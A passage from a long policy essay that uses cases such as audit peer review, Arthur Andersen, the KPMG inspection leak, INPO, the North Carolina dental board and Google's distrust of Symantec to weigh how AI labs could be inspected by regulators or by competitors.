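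An investigator with no friends at a company still depends on engineers who have friends there, and professional loyalty may keep them from telling her anything about their colleagues. There is a large survey on this point in medicine, where doctors have an ethical duty, and in many US states a legal one, to report colleagues who are unfit to practise.

DesRoches, Rao and colleagues (2010) surveyed a random sample of US doctors in seven specialties for *Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences Related to Impaired and Incompetent Colleagues*. Of 2,938 eligible doctors, 1,891 (64%) replied. Of those who replied, 64% completely agreed that doctors should report every significantly impaired or incompetent colleague. In the previous three years, 309 respondents (17%) had known directly of such a colleague where they worked, and two thirds of them had reported the most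 recent case.

The survey also asked these doctors whether they had ever stayed silent during that period for any of seven reasons, and they could choose more than one:

| Reason for not reporting | Share of the 309 doctors |
|---|---|
| Someone else was dealing with it | 19% |
| Nothing would happen as a result | 15% |
| Fear of retribution | 12% |
| It was not their responsibility | 10% |
| The colleague would be punished excessively | 9% |
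| They did not know how to report | 8% |
| It could easily happen to them | 8% |

These figures are shares of everyone who knew of a case, although American Medical News (2010) presented them as shares of the doctors who had failed to report. Each reason was therefore more common among the doctors who failed to report than the percentages suggest.

Only two of the reasons, excessive punishment and "it could happen to me", sound much like sympathy for a colleague, and both rank near the bottom. Doctors more often mentioned futility, fear or the belief that someone else would act. They may prefer to give those reasons because protecting a friend is awkward to admit, even anonymously. *The opioid‐impaired provider* suggests a less conscious cause, a "hidden curriculum" in which trainees pick up attitudes from senior doctors that contradict their coursework. The survey neither confirms nor rules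 this out.

Working conditions made a large difference. Among doctors who knew of a case, 76% of those in hospitals or clinics had reported it, but only 44% of those in practices with one or two doctors. DesRoches and colleagues suggest that doctors in small practices may not know the procedures, or may fear retaliation from doctors they depend on for referrals. Graduates of foreign medical schools reported 45% of the time, compared with 73% for US graduates, perhaps because they had more to fear. This gap is some evidence that loyalty to the group wasn't the main cause of silence, since one might expect outsiders to feel less loyalty and report more.

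The true share of doctors who stayed silent is probably higher, because the study relied on them to admit it. Some may also have mistaken an honest disagreement about treatment for incompetence. An editorial published with the study, quoted in Newswise's *Most physicians support reporting impaired incompetent colleagues* (2010), called for more education and better protection for whistleblowers. DesRoches and colleagues also wanted stronger regulation from outside the profession.

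### The Federal Reserve Bank of New York

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the US central bank, supervises some of the largest banks on Wall Street. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, gave David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, unlimited access after the 2008 crisis to find out why it had missed the danger.

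In a confidential 2009 report, Beim concluded that supervisors deferred too much to the banks and that examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses. The Bank's habit of seeking consensus weakened findings before they reached anyone outside. One employee told him they had seen capture set in within three weeks on the job. Beim urged the Bank to hire experts who would speak up, and to encourage them when they did.

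Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who had worked in bank compliance, joined the New York Fed in late 2011 as an examiner at Goldman Sachs. Her work included checking how Goldman handled conflicts of interest. She concluded that it had no company-wide policy that met the Federal Reserve's guidance. Michael Silva, who led the supervision team at Goldman, objected that Goldman plainly had some kind of policy and pressed her to change the finding. She refused, and the New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after about seven months.

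Segarra had secretly recorded some 46 hours of meetings, and in September 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published excerpts. In some, supervisors discussed a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander that Silva considered legal but "shady". They planned to ask Goldman whether the deal had needed the Federal Reserve's consent. Silva raised the point only mildly at the meeting, and afterwards a colleague worried that their questions might discourage Goldman from disclosing such things in future.

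The New York Fed replied that it dismissed Segarra entirely because of her performance, and it rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision. She sued in 2013 under a law that protects people who report breaches of a law or regulation. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2014 because the guidance she relied on was only advisory, and an appeals court upheld that decision in 2015. The courts therefore did not decide whether she was dismissed because of her finding.

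The recordings are unusual evidence because they preserve the tone in which supervisors spoke to a bank. But Segarra chose what to record, and journalists chose what to broadcast. She and Silva may also have sincerely disagreed about what counts as having a policy. Beim's findings are harder to dismiss because the Bank commissioned them before it hired Segarra. They describe two easily confused problems, deference to banks and fear of superiors. The first fits Kwak's theory, but an examiner who fears her boss may soften a report even if nobody at the Bank likes Goldman.

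Dudley told a Senate hearing in November 2014 that he saw a bank supervisor as more like a fire warden than a police officer on the beat. This view is defensible, because supervisors need banks to talk to them if they want early warning of trouble. It also illustrates Kwak's point about identity, because a fire warden is on the same side as the building's owner.

### Shared outlook or honest agreement?

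Readers of Kwak's work asked how anyone could prove that cultural capture happens. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he conceded that this is difficult because every regulatory decision has more than enough causes to explain it. He had written in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013) that the hardest part was distinguishing cultural capture from ordinary ideology. A regulator may favour light rules because she has thought about them and believes they work.

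Kwak's chapter offers two defences of that regulator. First, a bad result does not prove that a decision was bad, because even a good policy can turn out badly. Second, reasonable people could disagree about many of the decisions made before the crisis, since there were plausible arguments that freer markets would make credit cheaper. Kwak doubts that the crisis was just bad luck, but he does not think anyone can say that financial deregulation as a whole was clearly against the public interest as people understood it at the time.

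Errors that all favour the industry suggest that personal ties influence investigators, but do not prove it. If an entire profession learned the same mistaken theory, its members would make the same mistakes whether or not they had friends in banking. To isolate the effect of ties, researchers have to compare people with the same training but different connections. The Chinese studies do this, because all the auditors belonged to one profession but only some had attended the same university as the people they dealt with.

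Researchers also need an independent way to check which findings were right. Suppose that two panels of AI engineers read the same 100 incident files. The panel with no ties to the companies finds negligence in 30, and the panel with friends there finds it in only 20 of those 30. The gap shows that ties are associated with leniency, but the second panel may have understood the systems better. If later tests reveal serious faults in nine of the ten disputed cases, the connected panel was too lenient, but if they reveal a fault in only one, the unconnected panel was too harsh and the other panel's knowledge of the systems was useful.

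Hiding the company's name from investigators would help to separate loyalty from shared professional assumptions. If engineers with ties to the company judge a file more leniently only when they can see the name, loyalty is the better explanation. If the name makes no difference, but engineers from another industry judge the same facts much more harshly, the cause is more likely to be what AI engineers have learned to regard as normal. Those assumptions could still be wrong, and removing everyone with friends at the company would not correct them.

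How a group treats dissent is weaker evidence, but it is often the only kind available. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan told the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. The Fed's vice-chair and a former Treasury secretary strongly criticised him, and policy did not change. Experts routinely reject wrong ideas, so the rejection alone proves little. It would be stronger evidence if his critics had dismissed his evidence without examining it, or accepted weaker evidence from someone who agreed with them.

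A single investigation does not provide enough cases to compare, but parts of it can still be tested. In Segarra's case, examiners who had never worked with Goldman could have read its documents with the bank's name removed and judged them against the written guidance. The engineer's report on Lab B will depend partly on a manager's remark that the monitoring "needs love". Someone who does not know which company or manager the messages came from can read them and say whether they sound like an admission.

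## What happens when companies inspect their competitors?

The agency could ask Lab A to inspect Lab B instead of hiring a former Lab A engineer to do it. Lab A employs many people who understand monitoring software, and it has an obvious motive to look for faults in a competitor. This would be peer oversight, the inspection or discipline of a company by its competitors or by a body they control. AI developers have already tested one another's models, but three older American industries have much longer records of peer oversight.

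| Industry | Who inspected | Who saw the results | What followed a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large audit firms, until 2002 | A rival firm, which the reviewed firm hired | Anyone who looked in a public file | Training, extra reviews and, very rarely, expulsion |
| Nuclear power plants, since 1979 | An industry institute, with staff borrowed from other plants | The company and, in part, the heads of other companies | Pressure from other chief executives, dearer insurance and the threat of the regulator |
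| Chemical companies, in the 1990s | Mostly no one, as companies assessed themselves | Mainly the trade association | No explicit penalty |

### How Deloitte cleared Arthur Andersen

The audit profession set up its peer review system in 1977, when Congress was considering whether to regulate auditors after a series of scandals. The Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002) describes how it worked. About 1,200 firms, which audited some 17,000 public companies, agreed to a review every three years. Reviewers checked whether a firm's quality controls met professional standards and whether its staff followed them. They read a sample of audits, but a clean report gave assurance only about the firm's system, not about any particular audit. A committee of the profession accepted each report and put it in a public file. The Public Oversight Board, a five-member private body funded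 by dues from the audit firms, oversaw the process.

In November 2001 the energy company Enron announced that it would correct its accounts for the previous four years and the first half of 2001. Deloitte & Touche was less than a week from presenting its peer review of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Deloitte extended the review to examine a sample of audits from Andersen's Houston office, which had done most of the work on Enron, and Andersen's guidance on the kinds of transaction that Enron was correcting.

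Deloitte did not examine the Enron audits because investors had sued Andersen over them, and peer reviewers normally left out any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review*, Deloitte looked at 240 other audits and found "reasonable assurance" that Andersen's controls complied with professional standards. Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) reports that Deloitte criticised some of Andersen's documentation and its communication with clients' audit committees, but still passed the firm. The Board's staff spent about 700 hours overseeing the review and agreed with the verdict, but Andersen collapsed within the year.

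Deloitte may have followed the rules, since a firm can have sound controls and still fail on one client. But excluding disputed audits was a serious flaw. Lawsuits tend to follow audits that went wrong, so the rule kept reviewers away from the cases most likely to expose a weakness.

Andersen's verdict was one of several generous ones. According to CNN (2002), a report commissioned by former SEC chairman Arthur Levitt found that reviewers of the five largest firms often ignored serious mistakes in their final assessments. In January 2000 the SEC announced that PricewaterhouseCoopers had found more than 8,000 breaches of independence rules by its own people. The firm's peer review that year still produced a clean report, with a letter of comments attached. In the next round, KPMG cleared Ernst & Young, while Ernst & Young criticised the controls at McGladrey & Pullen, a much smaller firm.

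The Public Oversight Board believed that peer review had nonetheless improved auditing, and reviewers had made many firms retrain staff or accept closer monitoring. A 1996 government study found that most firms had effective quality controls, but it based that conclusion on peer review results, so it cannot show that the reviewers were strict enough.

### Why the firms spared each other

An accounting firm under review hired its own reviewer and could hire a different one next time. In 2000 an expert panel recommended that reviewers treat the Public Oversight Board as their main client, but the profession's peer review committee refused. There were only five very large firms, so a reviewer also had to expect that one of the others would soon review it. A harsh report might lead to a harsh one in return, and a public scandal at one firm would strengthen the case for government regulation of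 all of them.

Deloitte also had a reason to be harsh, because Andersen's clients would need another auditor if Andersen failed. No one can tell from a report which motive mattered more, or whether either did. The overall record fits firms going easy on each other better than it fits rivalry, and the Public Oversight Board wrote that the process had lost credibility because people saw it as "clubby".

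The Board could do little about this because the firms controlled its money. In late 1999 the SEC asked it to check whether audit firms were following the independence rules. In May 2000 the profession's own section for firms with public clients refused to pay for the checks. The five largest firms then agreed to a narrower version, but 18 months later the Board was still waiting for documents from them. It had no legal power to demand anything. Investigations into failed audits normally relied on public documents and on talks with firm representatives who had not done the audit. Disciplinary cases waited, often for years, until all lawsuits had ended.

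In January 2002 the SEC's new chairman, Harvey Pitt, proposed a different oversight body. According to the SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors*, he did not consult the Board, but the Board says he had discussed the plan with the profession. Three days later the Board voted to shut down. Although its chairman, Charles Bowsher, had been a partner at Andersen for ten years and his staff had agreed with Andersen's clean report, he led the Board's protest against the profession and called for an end to peer review of the biggest firms.

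### A board with exactly two accountants

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002 and created the PCAOB to take over inspecting audit firms. The PCAOB is a private non-profit body, but the SEC appoints its five members, approves its rules and can remove members for good cause. Public companies and brokers pay for it through a compulsory fee, so audit firms can't cut off its funds as they did to the previous overseer in 2000.

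The Act tries to give the PCAOB expertise without giving the accounting profession control of it. Exactly two of the PCAOB's five members must be, or have been, certified public accountants. If one of those two is the chair, they must not have practised for at least five years before appointment. All five members work full time and may not take money from an audit firm, except fixed retirement payments. Former members may not represent anyone before the PCAOB for a year after they leave, and the PCAOB can impose a similar ban of up to a year on former staff.

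PCAOB employees, not rival firms, carry out the inspections. They inspect firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and the PCAOB publishes a report on each inspection. The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year. The PCAOB's *Looking to the Future* argues that this gives firms a reason to make real improvements. However, a firm's clients may never learn how bad its controls were.

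### The leak to KPMG

At the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects US audit firms, the limit of two accountants applies only to board members, not to inspectors. Inspectors need to know how audits work, so many have worked for audit firms and may return to them. Former inspectors who joined KPMG brought confidential information about which of its audits the regulator planned to inspect.

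KPMG had done badly in PCAOB inspections and was eager to improve its results. According to the Justice Department, Brian Sweet left the PCAOB for KPMG and in 2015 gave his new superiors the confidential list of KPMG audits that inspectors planned to examine that year. Cynthia Holder, who had led inspections at the PCAOB, followed him to KPMG. Jeffrey Wada, her former colleague at the PCAOB, sent her the 2016 list. The SEC found that Wada leaked to her again in 2017, while he was looking for a job at KPMG.

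The leaked list was useful to KPMG because the firm could still change its files. According to a settled SEC order, after the 2016 leak senior KPMG staff organised a programme to review and revise the papers for audits the firm had already signed. The inspectors would then see better papers than the auditors had relied on. Investors gained nothing, because KPMG had already issued the audit reports.

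In June 2019 KPMG agreed to pay the SEC a $50 million penalty. The case also covered a separate matter in which, according to BTW Media, staff had shared answers to internal training exams and manipulated the scores needed to pass.

Prosecutors brought criminal charges against six people. Four pleaded guilty, and in 2019 a jury convicted David Middendorf, who had been responsible for audit quality at KPMG, and Wada. The main charge, fraud, depended on treating the PCAOB's inspection plans as property. A federal appeals court then held in another case, *Blaszczak*, that advance information about a planned regulation was not government property. Prosecutors conceded that their evidence against Middendorf and Wada was no longer sufficient, and in December 2023 the court sent their cases back for dismissal, the law firm King & Spalding reports. *Ex-KPMG Exec, Ex-Oversight Staffer Get Convictions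 Vacated* (Jarvis, 2024) reports that a judge vacated further convictions and guilty pleas in February 2024. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* adds that Holder and the three others who had pleaded guilty all had their convictions thrown out.

As a result, none of the six has a conviction in the case today. The courts ruled on what counts as property and did not decide whether the leaks took place. The SEC's penalty against KPMG still stands.

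The leak also complicates the finding by Hendricks and colleagues that audit firms had fewer deficiencies after hiring former PCAOB staff. Managers at KPMG tried to reduce deficiencies by learning which audits would be inspected and fixing those, which would look the same in the data as better auditing. One firm's scheme can't explain the whole pattern, but anyone who uses inspection scores to measure the benefit of hiring former inspectors has to rule out this kind of cheating.

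### The PCAOB in 2026

The PCAOB has come under heavy political pressure. George Kramer, who was a lawyer there for 12 years, describes this in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that part. The SEC then cut the PCAOB's budget and staff and replaced all but one of its board members. Thomson Reuters' *SEC names new PCAOB chairman and board members marking leadership shift* reports that the SEC's chairman had pushed out the PCAOB's previous head in July 2025.

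The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent 40 years at Ernst & Young and retired as an audit partner in 2019, according to Bramwell's *Retired EY Partner Tapped to Lead PCAOB*. He took office in February 2026, so he satisfies the five-year rule. His chief of staff also came from Ernst & Young, as did the SEC's chief accountant, who can rule on firms' challenges to inspection findings.

In August 2026 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) published unusually good results for the four largest audit firms. Its inspectors found serious deficiencies in 8% of the audits they examined in 2025, down from 26% in 2022 and 2023 and 20% in 2024. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% to 28% and then to 5% over the last three rounds. Kramer estimates that the chance of so large a drop at Ernst & Young occurring by luck is about 1 in 6,000. The four firms' reports all had the same date the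 year before, but this time Ernst & Young's came two months after the first two.

Kramer suspects that the PCAOB's board or the SEC struck out findings that the inspectors had proposed, though he admits this is speculation. The change in the statistics could have other causes. The firms may have become better at auditing, or inspectors may have chosen different audits or become more lenient. Outsiders can't check because the law keeps the draft reports confidential. Kramer also wants to know whether the officials from Ernst & Young recused themselves from decisions about their old firm, which the PCAOB and the SEC could easily disclose.

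The PCAOB also plans to inspect differently. CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections* describes Logothetis's proposal in June to give less weight to "a handful of audits in isolation" and more to firms' systems of quality control. He has a point, because inspectors do not choose audits at random and a few bad ones may not reflect a firm's work as a whole. But the old peer reviewers also judged firms' systems, and Deloitte found Andersen's sound without reading the Enron audits. In August, Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that the PCAOB was about to close its office for investors' concerns. Umesh (2026) reports in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* that in November the board approved a strategy through 2030 and a 2027 budget of $350 million, which still needs the SEC's approval.

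The Act moved oversight from the firms to a board that depends on the SEC. That protects inspectors from the firms' control of funding, but not from an SEC that wants them to do less.

### How nuclear companies police each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to *Oil & Gas Operational Reliability & Safety*, a presentation on what oil companies could learn from the electricity companies, the heads of the electricity companies concluded that they could deal with the consequences better together than separately. Before the end of the year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It is a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry runs or funds to set and enforce rules for its members.

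*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, is the standard account. After Three Mile Island, every nuclear company knew that another accident at any plant might turn the public against nuclear power and close every plant. A well-run company therefore had a direct interest in how the worst one operated.

To evaluate a plant, INPO sends a team of its own staff and experienced people from other companies' plants. They spend about two weeks on site, watching operators and maintenance crews at work. When practice falls far enough short of INPO's standards, the team writes up an "area for improvement" with its causes, and INPO works with the plant until the gap is closed. INPO official Jeff Place describes this stage in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). INPO also studies accidents and near misses and sends recommendations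 to every plant.

The plant receives an overall grade from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). INPO doesn't publish it, on the theory that people speak more freely to inspectors when their words won't end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. But Rees reports that INPO's president showed each plant's grade by name at a yearly meeting of chief executives, so those with poor grades had to sit among the people whose business they were putting at risk.

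The companies face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. They jointly own an insurer that requires INPO membership and takes the grades into account when it sets premiums. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, if the damage from a disaster exceeds the plant's insurance, every reactor owner in the country must contribute, and the bill can be more than $100 million per reactor.

A commenter on the blog of Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, recalls that INPO's early leaders got a couple of chief executives dismissed and threatened others with losing their certification and therefore their insurance. This recollection is unsourced and so is weak evidence, but it is consistent with what happened at Peach Bottom.

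### What it took to change Peach Bottom

The Philadelphia Electric Company ran the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. According to Rees, INPO's inspectors found the plant's problems early and criticised it repeatedly during the 1980s. INPO's president, Zack Pate, raised the problems with the company's top managers, who promised improvements, but little changed.

In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, ordered the plant to shut down because control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO now had much more influence, and in January 1988 it told the company's board that the recovery plan was inadequate and that the management culture was at fault. The chief executive and the president left within months.

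Unlike the auditors, INPO's inspectors were strict, even with a fellow member. But managers ignored the inspectors for years, and it took a government order to change that. Rees therefore considers the NRC's power necessary to INPO's success.

Not everyone saw the NRC as a fearsome regulator. POGO's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* accuses it of giving in to the nuclear industry. The title comes from an NRC official's complaint in 1987. If POGO is right, a regulator that acts only occasionally can still be enough, as long as it can close a plant. A closed reactor earns nothing while its owner buys electricity elsewhere, so even a small chance of a shutdown order is expensive.

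Nuclear plants became safer and more reliable after the 1979 accident, but it is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved. The NRC also tightened its rules, and companies had financial reasons to keep reactors running. INPO covers every nuclear power company in the country, so researchers can't compare members with non-members. INPO is also secretive, so the people who judge it a success rely heavily on what insiders tell them.

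### Responsible Care and the companies outside it

The chemical industry provides the comparison that nuclear power lacks. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations tend to write codes for their members when the public thinks an industry is dangerous or untrustworthy. The American chemical industry's association launched one, Responsible Care, in 1989. Members had to accept its principles and adopt codes on matters such as pollution and the safe handling of chemicals. They reported their own progress, and the programme had no explicit penalties for members that made no progress.

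In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They followed about 3,600 plants belonging to some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the government's Toxics Release Inventory, to which plants must report the toxic chemicals they release. Because some chemicals are much more harmful than others and large plants release more, King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's releases with those expected for its size and line of business.

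Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. Members and non-members both improved over the period, but members improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation "is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions". They attributed this to opportunism, since a company that joined shared in the programme's good name whether or not it spent anything on cleaner plants.

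Companies chose whether to join, so the study can't prove that membership slowed their progress in cutting pollution. Companies with hard-to-fix plants may have joined because they expected trouble. Reducing toxic releases is also only one of the programme's aims, and a company might have become better at preventing explosions without releasing less. But members had more pollution to cut and had publicly promised to cut it. If the programme had been working well, they should at least have kept pace with non-members.

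The association replied that it had since improved the programme. Its representative said a modern management system had replaced the old codes and a new security programme required third-party checks, according to *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) in Duke University's student newspaper, the Duke Chronicle. In the same article, Lenox attributed the industry's overall progress mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a government report credited the study with helping the programme achieve its promise. He names outside pressure, impartial checks and a forum for changing the rules as features of programmes that work.

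### When competitors have a reason to be strict

Chemical companies shared a reputation much as nuclear companies did, and the Bhopal disaster had damaged all of them. This was not enough to make them police each other. Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry suffers much of the harm when self-regulation fails, so each company is tempted to leave the effort to the others.

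A simple calculation shows what else has to be in place. An inspecting company gains from being strict if

Δp × S > R

Here Δp is how much a strict inspection lowers the chance of a disaster at the inspected company, S is what such a disaster would cost the inspector, and R is what the inspector loses by being strict, for example through a harsh review in return. Suppose a strict report by Lab A would cut the chance of a disaster at Lab B from 3% to 1%, but Lab B would retaliate with a report that cost Lab A $60 million. If a disaster at Lab B would cost Lab A $5 billion, strictness saves Lab A an expected $100 million, so it should accept the retaliation. If Lab A would instead gain $1 billion from customers leaving Lab B after a disaster, strictness costs it an expected $20 million on top of the $60 million.

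Shared liability, which the Price-Anderson Act requires, raises S. The large audit firms did not share liability, and when Andersen fell its clients went to its rivals. An outside enforcer mainly raises Δp, because a finding prevents nothing if managers can ignore it, as they did for years at Peach Bottom. An enforcer can also punish an inspector who hides findings. R depends partly on how many companies take part. INPO drew on more than 50 companies and had a permanent staff, so managers of a criticised plant had no obvious way to retaliate against one inspector, whereas each of the five big audit firms had only four others of its size.

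AI companies resemble auditors more than nuclear operators in how little liability they share. A catastrophe at Lab B might badly hurt Lab A, but lesser failures are far more common, and Lab A could expect to gain from those. American law doesn't make one AI developer pay for another's accident, and the developers have no common insurer that bases premiums on their safety grades.

The United States also has no agency that licenses frontier AI models as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. If Lab A's inspectors reported that Lab B's monitoring was failing, Lab B could ignore them. Courts can award damages afterwards, but lawsuits take years and may discourage candour, as they did in auditing.

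The small number of frontier developers is a further problem, because any two of them would soon have inspected each other. Nuclear companies in INPO's early years also had local monopolies, so a plant manager could show visitors everything without losing a customer. Lab B would be showing its methods to a company that wants its customers. It would have good reason to restrict what Lab A saw, and to suspect that a harsh report was an attempt to harm a competitor.

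Legislators could change some of this by making developers share the cost of a disaster and giving a regulator the power to suspend a model. An institute with its own staff could make retaliation harder, though it would have to recruit from the same companies it inspected. Until then, a lenient report from Lab A on Lab B would deserve little trust, as Deloitte's report on Andersen did. If Lab A's inspectors did find something serious, the agency would still need the power to make Lab B fix it.

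## Do companies use oversight to hurt their rivals?

If Lab A inspected Lab B, Lab B's managers might worry that Lab A would exaggerate a fault, or accuse them of breaking a rule that does not exist, and then sign up Lab B's customers. Dentists in North Carolina did something similar through a state licensing board. Google has also policed companies it competes with, but much of its evidence was public, so outsiders could check whether its accusations were fair.

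### The dentists and the tooth-whiteners

The North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners licenses the state's dentists. By law, six of its eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. The seventh was a dental hygienist, and the governor appointed the eighth to represent consumers.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015) describes how the state's dental board acted against its members' competitors. Dentists in the state began whitening teeth in the 1990s, and most of the board's members earned substantial fees from it. By 2003 non-dentists were offering the service for less. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the newcomers' low prices and seldom about harm to customers. The board put one of its dentists in charge of an investigation, and neither its hygienist nor its consumer member took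 part. From 2006 it sent at least 47 official letters telling whiteners and their suppliers to stop, often warning that practising dentistry without a licence is a crime. It also wrote to shopping malls, suggesting that they consider expelling whitening kiosks. The non-dentists then stopped offering the service.

State law did not say whether whitening teeth counted as dentistry. The board could have asked a court, or written a formal rule for an independent commission to review, but it sent letters instead.

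The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, charged the board in 2010 with unfairly shutting out competitors. The board argued it was protecting the public, but the FTC found "a wealth of evidence" that whitening by non-dentists was safe. The board also argued that, as a state agency, it was immune from federal antitrust law, which generally leaves states free to limit competition as a matter of policy.

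The Supreme Court rejected the claim of immunity six to three. A board controlled by people who work in the market it regulates is immune only if the state has a clear policy of limiting competition and actively supervises how the board applies it. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision, not just whether the board followed its procedures, and must have the power to veto or change it. The supervisor must actually carry out this review and may not be an active participant in the market.

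The majority did not accuse the dentists of bad faith. It reasoned that professional standards can blend with a wish to keep out competitors in ways that even the people involved find hard to see. Thompson's account of conflicts of interest also doesn't require proof of a bad motive.

Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought the board was plainly a state agency and this settled the matter. He also doubted that states could apply the new test, because the majority had not said how many market participants amount to control, or whether a dentist who pauses their practice to serve a short term on the board still counts as one. An engineer on two years' leave from Lab A would raise the same question. Alito added that a dental board made up of accountants would be less biased but know little about dentistry.

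When a board loses its immunity, its members must follow the same antitrust rules as any other group of competitors, but they have not necessarily broken those rules. Suppose a US state created an AI safety board and gave most of the seats to employees of AI developers. If the board ordered Lab B to withdraw a model, its members would be taking a serious legal risk unless an independent state official had reviewed the order. A private body set up by the developers would have an even weaker claim to immunity. The ruling concerns bodies that get their power from a state, and Congress could set different terms for a national one.

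### How browser makers police certificate authorities

When someone opens their bank's website, the browser must check that the site belongs to the bank and not to a thief who has intercepted the connection. To make this possible, companies called certificate authorities confirm that an applicant controls a web address and then issue a digitally signed certificate, which the browser verifies on each visit. Browsers rely on lists of trusted authorities. According to Chromium's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.6*, visitors can see a warning or an error page if a site's certificate comes from an authority that is not on Chrome's list.

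A trusted authority can usually issue a certificate for any website, even one that has never been its customer, so one careless authority can help an impostor pose as almost any bank. To prevent this, browser makers set rules for authorities and remove those that break them. Few websites will pay for a certificate that makes Chrome display an error, so removal can destroy an authority's business without a decision by a court or regulator.

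### Google's case against Symantec

Symantec, a security company, ran several of the largest certificate authorities. In 2015 it admitted issuing 23 test certificates without the knowledge of the organisations whose web addresses they covered, including Google. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2015) reports that the company's staff found several more in a few minutes by searching public certificate logs. Google shared its results with other browser makers so they could check them, and Symantec then found another 164.

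On 19 January 2017, an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, revealed a second problem when he posted a list of about 270 suspicious certificates from the same kind of log. Several authorities had issued them. Symantec traced 127 of them to CrossCert, a South Korean company it had allowed to approve and issue certificates in its name.

In March Google announced that the number of faulty certificates had grown from 127 to "at least 30,000" and proposed to phase out trust in every existing Symantec certificate. Symantec called this untrue. One of its executives told customers that only 127 certificates were faulty and that they had harmed no one, according to iTnews' *Symantec slams Google's TLS cert penalty measures*. eWEEK reports that Symantec also complained that Google had singled it out, although several authorities had issued certificates on Ayer's list.

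*CA/Symantec Issues*, a record kept by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, explains the gap between the two figures. Investigators had confirmed 127 faulty certificates. CrossCert had issued more than 10,000 certificates in all, and three other partner companies more than 20,000. Google's figure was therefore roughly the total issued by these four partners, which Symantec had failed to supervise properly. Describing all of those certificates as faulty was misleading.

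Symantec's figure was also misleading, because no one knew how many of the other certificates were sound. Symantec had relied on outside audits to monitor its partners. One audit found untrained staff issuing certificates on an insecure network, and Symantec had not noticed that CrossCert had narrowed the scope of its own audit to save money.

*Symantec Response T* (Medin, 2017) gave the company's detailed defence. It said that CrossCert's managers had overridden warnings from Symantec's software. Symantec had cut off CrossCert's access on the day of Ayer's post, and by the next day it had cancelled the 31 faulty certificates still in use. It had also begun to recheck all the rest. Symantec objected to cancelling thousands of certificates at once because that would disrupt websites with no known security problem. Ryan Sleevi, the Google engineer who had written the March proposal, replied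 with a long list of questions, including which part of the industry's rules allowed Symantec to leave suspect certificates in use while it rechecked them.

After Symantec replied, Mozilla struck two allegations from its record, one about insecure software and one about further partner companies, because it had no good evidence against Symantec's account. It also described the closure of the partner programme as swift and comprehensive. Most of the other findings stood, and Symantec confirmed that the record was accurate.

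### Removing a company that was too big to remove at once

In early 2015 Symantec had issued more than 30% of all valid certificates. If Chrome had rejected them all at once, users would have seen errors across the web and might have learned to ignore security warnings. Google first planned to reduce the maximum lifetime Chrome would accept for Symantec's certificates in steps, from 33 months to nine.

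Google put the plan to a public mailing list, where some website owners called it a witch hunt. One wrote that Google was hurting tens of thousands of innocent bystanders to punish their supplier. Others found the timetable so confusing that they could not work out when their own sites would break.

In July 2017 Google settled on a simpler plan, which Markham relayed in *Final Decision by Google on Symantec* (2017). In April 2018 Chrome would reject Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, when Symantec was first required to log all its certificates publicly. In October 2018 it would reject all certificates from Symantec's old systems. The first deadline was eight months later than Google had originally proposed, to give website owners time to switch. According to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to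 a competitor, DigiCert, which would issue new certificates from its own systems.

The discussion changed the timetable, but Google still made the decision itself. It first used the procedure for changing Chrome's web features, in which designated reviewers approve a proposal. In July it skipped that approval and treated the matter as a decision about its own product. Symantec could answer the accusations in public but had no independent body to appeal to.

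### Google as judge and competitor

On 26 January 2017, a week after Ayer's post and two months before the proposal against Symantec, Google announced in *The foundation of a more secure web* (Hurst, 2017) that it would run its own top-level certificate authority. Experts immediately raised possible conflicts of interest, according to TechTarget's *Google creates its own root certificate authority*. Google also asked Mozilla to trust this authority's certificates in Firefox, and said it would offer them to the public. Mozilla invited public comments on the request in August 2018.

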